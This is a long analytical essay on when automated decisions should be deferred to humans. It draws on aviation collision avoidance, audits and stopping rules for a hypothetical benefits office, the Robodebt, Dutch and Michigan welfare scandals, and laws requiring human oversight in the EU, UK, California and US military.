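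An air traffic controller can't leave an urgent decision until tomorrow, as a radiologist can with a scan. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing cargo plane were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, and he noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

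Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS, issued a command to climb. The Boeing also carried TCAS. The units on two converging aircraft exchange signals and choose opposite directions, so the Boeing's unit issued a command to descend. The Boeing's crew followed that command, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend without knowing what the units had advised. Both aircraft descended, and they collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS commands. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

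Either instruction would probably have worked if everyone had followed the same one. The German investigators found that the rules for handling conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had already come within a few hundred feet of each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction over the system's advice.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system's command even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must stop directing the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

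The priority rule favours TCAS because of what it and a controller can each do in half a minute, although controllers are better than TCAS at most of a controller's work. The TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate automatically, whereas a controller who redirects one aircraft may not know what the other is about to do. Just as important, the rule is set before the emergency, when there is time to think. Asking each crew to judge between the two sources would have been the worst arrangement, because each crew's best choice depended on what the other crew did.

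A benefits office has deadlines, though it seldom has to act within seconds. It should decide in advance what happens by default if no officer has looked at a claim for emergency help by, say, Friday. Paying a small provisional sum is a sensible default if a week without money does more harm than a payment the office may not recover.

### How the rules fail

All these calculations depend on the machine's estimate of its own chance of error. If it estimates 10% on claims where it is wrong 30% of the time, the office will let the machine decide claims that should go to a person, at an expected cost of £150 each instead of £120. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different kinds of answer. If a machine's estimates are consistently too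 low but still rank its answers correctly by risk of error, they are fairly easy to correct using past results. Li and Steyvers note that a machine whose estimates don't separate its good answers from its bad ones usually needs to be redesigned or retrained.

Machines can also make mistakes when conditions change. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the facts fit more than one answer, from unfamiliar ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A machine that detects ambiguous cases well may still give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar ones, because many common models learn only how facts relate to answers, not which combinations of facts are normal. The benefits office's machine could therefore process a claim involving a new kind of employment contract with 95% confidence. A separate filter that compares each claim with past claims can catch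 some of these cases.

A supplier can also change the conditions by updating the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of a mammogram reader used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but it also changed the effect of the rule "two radiologists for a score of 10", even though its wording stayed the same. The share of interval cancers that received the top score was about 45% with both versions, so under the MASAI rule more than half of these cancers would be read by only one radiologist.

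A sorting rule can also change how often reviewers are wrong, because it alters which claims reach them. The 20% error rate came from officers who saw every kind of claim. If the machine keeps the easy ones, officers might be wrong on 35% of what remains. A claim on which the machine has a 30% chance of error would then cost £195 to review and £150 to leave alone, so the rule would be sending officers claims on which they do worse than the machine. Officers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, object that existing methods assume a reviewer is as good at the end of a long shift as at the start. Their method factors in how many cases a person has already handled before passing on another.

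Finally, the machine can refer more cases than the staff can handle. Suppose that the office receives 1,000 claims a month, of which the machine refers 200 to officers, who can handle 220. A large employer then closes, claims rise to 1,500 a month, and a quarter of them are too uncertain for the machine to decide. Officers now receive 375 claims a month, and after six months 930 are waiting, which is more than four months' work.

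In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that the longer the queue, the less sure the machine needs to be before it decides a claim itself, because each claim that joins the queue delays those behind it. But under this rule the office would trust the machine with more doubtful claims just after a shock, when the machine's confidence is least reliable. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies another way to shorten the queue, spending more on the automated service so that it resolves more cases, which helps only if the extra cases really are resolved.

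### Audits, overrides and stopping rules

Saketos and colleagues point out that nobody checks the claims the machine decides itself, so the office learns about its mistakes only on the claims it passes on. This makes all the other problems harder to notice. If the machine wrongly assigns high confidence to some type of claim, it stops sending that type for review, and the office loses the evidence needed to correct the error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a program in routine hospital use that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Everyday use had not exposed the program's weakness, but an outside test gave it a score of 0.63 for telling patients with sepsis from the rest, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1.

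The remedy is to audit a random sample of the claims that the machine keeps, perhaps 40 out of 800 a month. One officer's opinion is not a good enough check when officers are wrong 20% of the time. She would disagree with the machine on about 22% of the claims if its error rate was 3%, and on 26% if it was 10%, a difference too small to notice in a few months. The audit needs a more accurate check, such as a panel that phones the claimant and discusses the file.

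An ordinary officer can still decide each audited claim first, without knowing that it is an audit or what the machine decided. The office can then compare the officer's errors with the machine's, case by case. The officers also keep seeing ordinary claims, which should help them recognise unusual ones.

A stopping rule sets in advance the audit result that will suspend the machine. Over six months the office would audit 240 claims and expect about seven mistakes at a 3% error rate, or 24 at 10%. If it agreed to stop at 15, it would have less than a 1% chance of a false alarm at the lower rate and about a 98% chance of catching the higher one. It should not wait six months to act on serious mistakes, and a single wrongful eviction might be enough to suspend the machine for one category of claims. The office should agree on the limit beforehand because, by the time mistakes appear, managers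 will have savings they want to protect.

Officers also need real power to override the machine. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report for NASA on dividing work in the cockpit, lists mismatches between responsibility and authority among the things to test for. If the automation has the authority to act but the pilot remains responsible for the result, the pilot has to monitor it, which adds work the designer may not have counted. An officer is in the same position if she can accept the machine's answer with one click but needs a manager's signature to change it. She should be able to phone the claimant, change the outcome herself and recall a claim the machine has already decided. The office should also record what happened after each override.

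Suspending the machine also requires enough people to take over its work. If it decides 800 claims a month and the officers can handle 220, suspending it completely would create a backlog of at least 580 claims in the first month, and a manager who knows that will hesitate to do it. The office can make suspension easier by suspending one type of claim at a time, by making provisional payments, or by keeping more trained officers than it needs while the machine is working well.

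## What happened when governments automated decisions about people?

A stopping rule is useful only if managers are willing to follow it. In January 2017, Australia's Department of Human Services paused a program, known as Robodebt, that was sending welfare recipients demands for money that many of them did not owe. The department worked on some of the technical problems, restarted the program a few months later, and kept using the same calculation until November 2019.

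A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), is the main source for how the scheme worked.

### How the program produced a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to the welfare department, while employers report what they paid each worker to the tax office, often as an annual total. Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two was a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing the ones most likely to contain a large overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch was still unexplained, required the employer to supply more exact pay records.

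Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The department wrote to tell her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or if she confirmed the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. It then recalculated her benefit from the averages, treated anything she had been paid above that as a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

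Suppose a student with no job receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight from July, when the Australian tax year starts, to December. She then graduates, works from January to June and earns $2,000 a fortnight, or $26,000 in all. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight (an invented rule).

| July to December (13 fortnights) | What happened | What averaging assumed |
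|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpaid in total | $0 | $5,850 |

With the penalty, the department would demand $6,435, although she had received exactly what she was legally entitled to. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked for her if her employer had reported that the job ran from January to June, but employers only had to report the tax year. Checking the letter carefully would not have helped her, because the $26,000 was correct and confirming it would have triggered the debt. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the royal commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

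To disprove a debt, people might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It also wrote to former recipients at addresses they might have left years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the program had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

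Officials had counted 866,857 mismatches in three tax years. They expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

### Why it lasted

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with a law that required actual fortnightly income. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would assess income the same way as before.

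According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal. In 2017, another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies. The commission found serious corrupt conduct by those two officials and cleared four other people. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

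The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the program's debts were accurate given the information available, and ministers relied on this report whenever anyone questioned the scheme. Meanwhile, members of the welfare appeals tribunal were ruling that averaged earnings alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's earnings. It did not appeal, so no higher body considered the question. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. In August 2018 a law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

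Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence, and the government conceded the second case. It stopped raising debts from averages alone that November. In 2020 it announced refunds, which came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, and it cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

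The refunds only returned people's own money. Compensation came through a class action, which paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That averages A$3,800 each, before any share for the company that financed the case. The lawyers expected to start paying before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put the scheme's cost to the government at A$565 million before this second settlement.

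### A bad rule or a bad machine?

The software sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and it could count a job twice if it failed to match two versions of the employer's name. But the student's debt would still have been false if the software had worked as designed. In 2015 the department ran a version in which staff did the work by hand using the same tax data, so the unlawful method did not require a computer.

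The royal commission on Robodebt found a "quest for savings" and little thought about how the scheme would affect recipients. This points to a simpler motive than the one MIT Sloan Management Review describes, which was to make decisions fairer by removing human judgement.

Automation mattered because it removed a limit on how many people the department could pursue. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to work through the 866,857 mismatches. The department had a reason to choose cases carefully when each debt took an officer's time. Once raising a debt took almost no staff time, the department could send a false one to anybody and leave that person to check it.

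The older human system was not very good either. Officers examined only about 7% of the mismatches in a typical year, so some people presumably kept money that others had to repay. However, the royal commission thought the reviewed files had probably yielded most of the money. Officials could also misread the law independently of Robodebt. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the welfare agencies had for years unlawfully divided people's pay between benefit periods when a payslip covered more than one.

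The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is strong evidence that human review alone would not have been enough in the Robodebt case, although one lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". From 2013 a program at the Dutch tax authority gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how being a foreign national raised the score, and how officials received no explanation of why a family had scored highly.

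Dutch officials also applied a harsh rule. A family that had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it if it could not prove that it had paid a few hundred euros of its own share of the fees. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The score helped determine whom officials investigated, but it did not set the size of the debt. Officials also treated people unjustly without using a score. In 2014 a team stopped the benefits of about 300 families largely because they all used the same childminding agency.

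Michigan went further than the Netherlands in removing people from the decisions. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not earned them. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum.

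The state later reviewed the program's fraud findings, Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. Of the 40,195 that the program had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a person had taken some part, 44% were wrong. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But staff involvement was a poor safeguard, because 44% of those findings were still wrong.

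### Appeals that change nothing

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. In 2022 the government began accepting applications only online and relying on automatic checks of bank accounts and official databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. The number of beneficiaries fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process, but the government also tightened the income test that year, so the software probably did not cause all of it.

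Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they argued the databases had an error rate of 33% and the agency had rejected 99% of appeals. These are one side's figures, but if they are even roughly right, the appeals cannot have been an independent check. Repeating the same database search would produce about that rejection rate, while reviewers with better evidence would have overturned far more than 1% of the refusals they reviewed.

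The High Court ruled in January 2025 that several of the regulations were unconstitutional. The judge thought the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*). The government appealed, and the Treasury warned that obeying the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people now receive the grant.

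In Australia, by contrast, tribunal members were independent and interpreted the law correctly, but the department applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed. Even a good appeal system corrects mistakes one at a time, and only for people who understand the decision well enough to challenge it. Somebody therefore also needs the power to suspend a rule that produces 100,000 debts.

Unlawful or harsh rules therefore seem to best explain why so many of the Australian and Dutch decisions were wrong, while weak appeals and powerless staff help explain why they continued for years. Michigan is a better example of faulty technology, though its managers chose to let the program treat a failure to reply as fraud. The former tribunal member Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since Robodebt protect individuals better but do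 little about the structural reasons why governments take such risks.

### Australia's unfinished response

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could examine. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated systems. The government accepted both recommendations and consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it announced that it would develop a framework for federal agencies, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026). From 10 December 2026 a separate privacy rule requires organisations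 to disclose what kinds of significant decisions their programs make with personal information.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, tried to move faster by introducing a bill in September 2026. It would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override them, and a right to quick review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards.

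Since late 2025 an algorithm has determined how much funding older Australians get for care at home. A trained assessor collects the information but cannot change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the health department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a legal power to substitute a different decision. The department planned a narrower review process for exceptional cases, starting in January 2027.

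The Ombudsman did not test how often the algorithm was wrong. Of the reviews listed by the Aged Care Guide, 92 upheld the original decision and 132 (59%) changed it or set it aside. The error rate among all decisions could be much lower, because mostly people who suspect a mistake ask for a review. The department also has a reasonable argument for standardisation. Funding is limited, and if some assessors override generously, people with stricter assessors may get less than their share. That concern justifies recording and comparing overrides, but it hardly justifies banning them.

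### Automation that worked

Tax offices in Denmark, Sweden and many other countries fill in people's tax returns with figures from employers and banks, and taxpayers then correct or confirm them. Australia's tax office does this too, using the same kind of employer data as Robodebt. The student's $26,000 was accurate and would produce a correct tax bill, because income tax depends on earnings over the year. Robodebt produced a false debt by applying that figure to her benefit, which depended on what she earned in each fortnight.

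Lucas Goodman and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the US government could accurately pre-fill only 41–48% of tax returns from the records it held. The rest depended on facts the government did not have, such as certain deductions or business expenses.

A government can also pay people before they apply. In 2020 the US tax agency used tax and benefit records to send most Americans a pandemic relief payment. By late May it had made about 157 million payments, and a Treasury inspector later found that it had calculated 98% of the amounts correctly. Staff could not have reviewed that many applications by hand in two months. But the agency also sent about 1.1 million payments to people who had died, and in September it had to write to roughly nine million people who did not normally file tax returns and might have missed the payment.

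### Are favourable decisions safer to automate?

These successes suggest a simple policy in which the machine grants benefits by itself but a person must decide every refusal. In the invented benefits office, the machine would grant 640 of the 1,000 claims and pass the other 360 to officers. Suppose the officers make mistakes on these claims at their usual rates, wrongly refusing 60 in every 700 entitled people and wrongly paying 140 in every 300 who are not entitled.

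| | Machine decides everything | Machine grants, officers decide the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 80 | 7 |
| Wrongful grants | 20 | 151 |
| Right in total | 900 | 842 |

The policy makes the office less accurate but prevents nearly all the wrongful refusals. It does less harm than the machine alone if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful grant, which seems a modest assumption when people depend on the money. The gain would shrink if officers knew the machine had not granted a claim and refused it for that reason.

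The policy works less well when money is limited, as it is in Australian aged care, because a generous award to one person can mean a longer wait for another. Automatic grants can also leave people out without refusing them. The Americans who did not file tax returns received no refusal letter to appeal against. An office would have to search for such people, perhaps by comparing its payments with school or health records.

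A favourable decision can also turn into an adverse one later. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates and with few early checks, and many families discovered the problem only when the authority demanded the money back. The US relief payments carried much less of this risk because, although the agency often had to use an old tax return, the law did not make people repay the difference if their income had since risen.

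## What human involvement does the law require?

Most laws on automated decisions treat human involvement as a main protection, even though 44% of the Michigan fraud findings in which staff took some part were wrong. These laws differ in which decisions they cover and what the person has to do.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | Human role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Usually, to intervene if the affected person asks | In force since 2018 |
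| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses of AI, such as hiring | To understand the system and be able to overrule or stop it | Applies to most listed uses from 2 December 2027 |
| UK data-protection law, Articles 22A–22D | Serious decisions without meaningful human involvement | To intervene if the affected person asks | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | To corroborate the machine's output with other evidence | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
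| US federal memo M-25-21 | Decisions for which AI output is "a principal basis" | Trained staff, and an appeal for those affected | Issued April 2025 |
| US military Directive 3000.09 | Use of force with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | To exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement | President ordered an update in June 2026 |

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or a similarly serious effect on them, which the refusal of a loan can have. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention,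 express their view and contest the decision.

A bank could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by employing a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. The EU's data-protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed another way of avoiding the rule. A bank in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied information.

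The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to question about the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

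The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, but its reasoning seems to extend to a score that an office produces for its own staff. If officers refuse 97 of every 100 claims that the machine rates as doubtful, the rating is close to being the decision, even if an officer signs the letter. The court gave no figure for "strongly", so an office whose officers refuse 70 of the 100 cannot be sure whether the reasoning applies to it.

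The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, a company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can stop people getting a loan among the high-risk uses.

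Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the students in the simulated cockpit knew the computer could be wrong and usually followed its bad advice anyway. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though legislators can exempt the police and border authorities.

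Most users don't have to comply with any of this yet. The EU moved the deadline for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI used as a safety component in products to August 2028, according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

### Safeguards instead of a ban in Britain

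Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, on almost any lawful basis, if they tell people about the decision and let them put their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

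A right of challenge helps only people who use it. The machine in the invented benefits office wrongly refuses 80 people. If a quarter of them ask for a human review, 20 get one and 60 do not, however good the reviewers are. Reviewers also see an unrepresentative sample, because the people who ask are likely to be more confident and better informed than those who don't.

The legal safeguards still apply only to solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". An organisation that claims such involvement therefore escapes the safeguards, as it would have escaped the earlier ban.

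The ICO published detailed draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. Consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's website still described the guidance as a draft in June, so the details may change. According to Inside Privacy, under the draft a reviewer must take an active rather than token part, and should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designer finishes before any real person's case arrives. A program that only applies a rule that a person has set, such as refusing one type of payment card, falls outside the law because it makes no "decision" in the relevant sense.

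The requirement to be active matters because authority and competence are not enough. Cigna's doctors presumably had both, but if ProPublica's account is right, they took no real part in the refusals they signed. In its older guidance on AI, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh the machine's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and be able to go against it.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

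Alongside the draft guidance, the ICO published a report on recruitment, for which it talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their tools supported decisions that people made. The ICO concluded that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement, and that the tools were making decisions with serious effects on applicants. Those employers probably owed applicants safeguards that they were not providing.

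Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 100 and chooses ten people to interview. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose every interviewee, but nobody considered the other 1,900 applicants, so their rejections look like automated decisions.

The employers took part voluntarily, so they are not a representative sample. Employers with something to hide had good reason not to take part, which suggests that the problem may be worse among other employers. Inside Privacy's summary does not give the number of employers that had mislabelled their tools, so the finding cannot be used to estimate how common the mistake is.

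It does cast doubt on the other available figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's costs and benefits, cites a 2024 government survey in which only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions. The ICO infers that true automation is rare because many systems "retain a level of human involvement". A simpler explanation for some of the low reporting is that businesses answered the survey as the employers had answered the ICO. The same caution applies to another survey the assessment cites, in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs.

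### Evidence from outside the machine

California's SB 947 requires a human reviewer to have evidence as well as authority. The obvious background is Amazon's warehouses. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told US labour regulators that its system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings or dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which retells the dispute, notes that Amazon had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year at a Baltimore warehouse that employed about 2,500 people.

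Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own output, peer reviews and witness interviews as suitable evidence. Employers may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds to be wrong, incomplete or misleading.

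Requiring a supervisor to find a second source is a better test of human involvement than giving her the power to override, because she can hold that power for years without using it. To find a second source, she must learn something about the worker. She might discover, for example, that his scanner was idle because a conveyor had broken.

However, the evidence may not be independent. A worker's file could contain three warnings that the same system generated from the same scanner, and a hurried reviewer could use them to corroborate a fourth. The word "primarily" also lets employers argue that a score was only one factor among several.

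Enforcement also looks weak, because workers can't sue under the Act and the penalty is up to $500 per violation. If each of those 300 Baltimore dismissals had broken such a law once, Amazon would have owed at most $150,000. But Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, told the Guardian that the law and a companion bill "have teeth", and complained about how many requirements an employer has to meet for each tool.

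British public law has long required officials to look for evidence, whether or not they use a computer. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside, a council near Manchester, to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

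For a benefits officer, this duty is in one way more useful than a right to human review, because it concerns what she found out, while the data-protection rules mainly concern whether she took part. If a benefit depended on fortnightly income, an officer who spent 20 minutes thinking about an annual figure would have been involved in the decision but would still have lacked the fortnightly figures she needed, as officials did under Robodebt.

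But the duty is easy to satisfy, because judges generally intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries sufficient. The duty binds public bodies, not banks or private employers, and a claimant normally has to start a court case within three months.

### "Appropriate" judgement over force

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

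The standard does not require an operator to control the weapon continuously, and it has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right amount of judgement varies with the situation. This is a fair argument, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days.

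Vagueness becomes a problem when conditions change after the human has decided. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves a drone attack on a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks in the area. The commander judged the formation a lawful target, but nobody has judged whether each vehicle the drones now find belongs to it.

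The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned about a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would reduce the risks of any change that limited human judgement or shortened testing.

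A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would put the standard into law. The present directive requires designs that allow judgement, whereas the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This difference matters because a system can allow judgement without ensuring that anyone exercises it, as Cigna's did. The draft would also require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and that records are kept of how it selected targets. It would ban autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

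Such rules need staff to apply them. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on a government audit. Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April. The Senate draft would make a testing office responsible for checking autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

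### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies depend on abilities that people mostly lack. For the policies to work, officials would have to notice which outputs are wrong and override them without changing the correct ones, but experiments on automation bias suggest that they often fail at both.

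His more serious criticism is that the promise of oversight legitimises systems that an agency should not use at all. Suppose a vendor admits that its fraud score is unreliable but adds that an officer will make the final decision. The agency may then accept a score it would have refused to use for automated decisions, although the officer has no good way of telling which scores are wrong. In this case ineffective oversight is worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to confront the score's defects.

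In 2019, Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as rubber stamps. Rules written for fully automated decisions do not apply to these systems, because a person is involved.

A person who rubber-stamps an automated decision may also take the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who had little control over what the system did (quoted by SmarterArticles).

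In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had no adequate plan for operators who became complacent. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

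Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking at a phone for much of the journey. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had called impossible 35 years earlier, and only she faced criminal charges. Data-protection law is better designed in this respect because it places the main duties on the organisation, as SB 947 does on the employer, rather than on the clerk who reviews the output, although the clerk can still lose her job over a decision that she had 30 seconds to check.

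### Replies to Green

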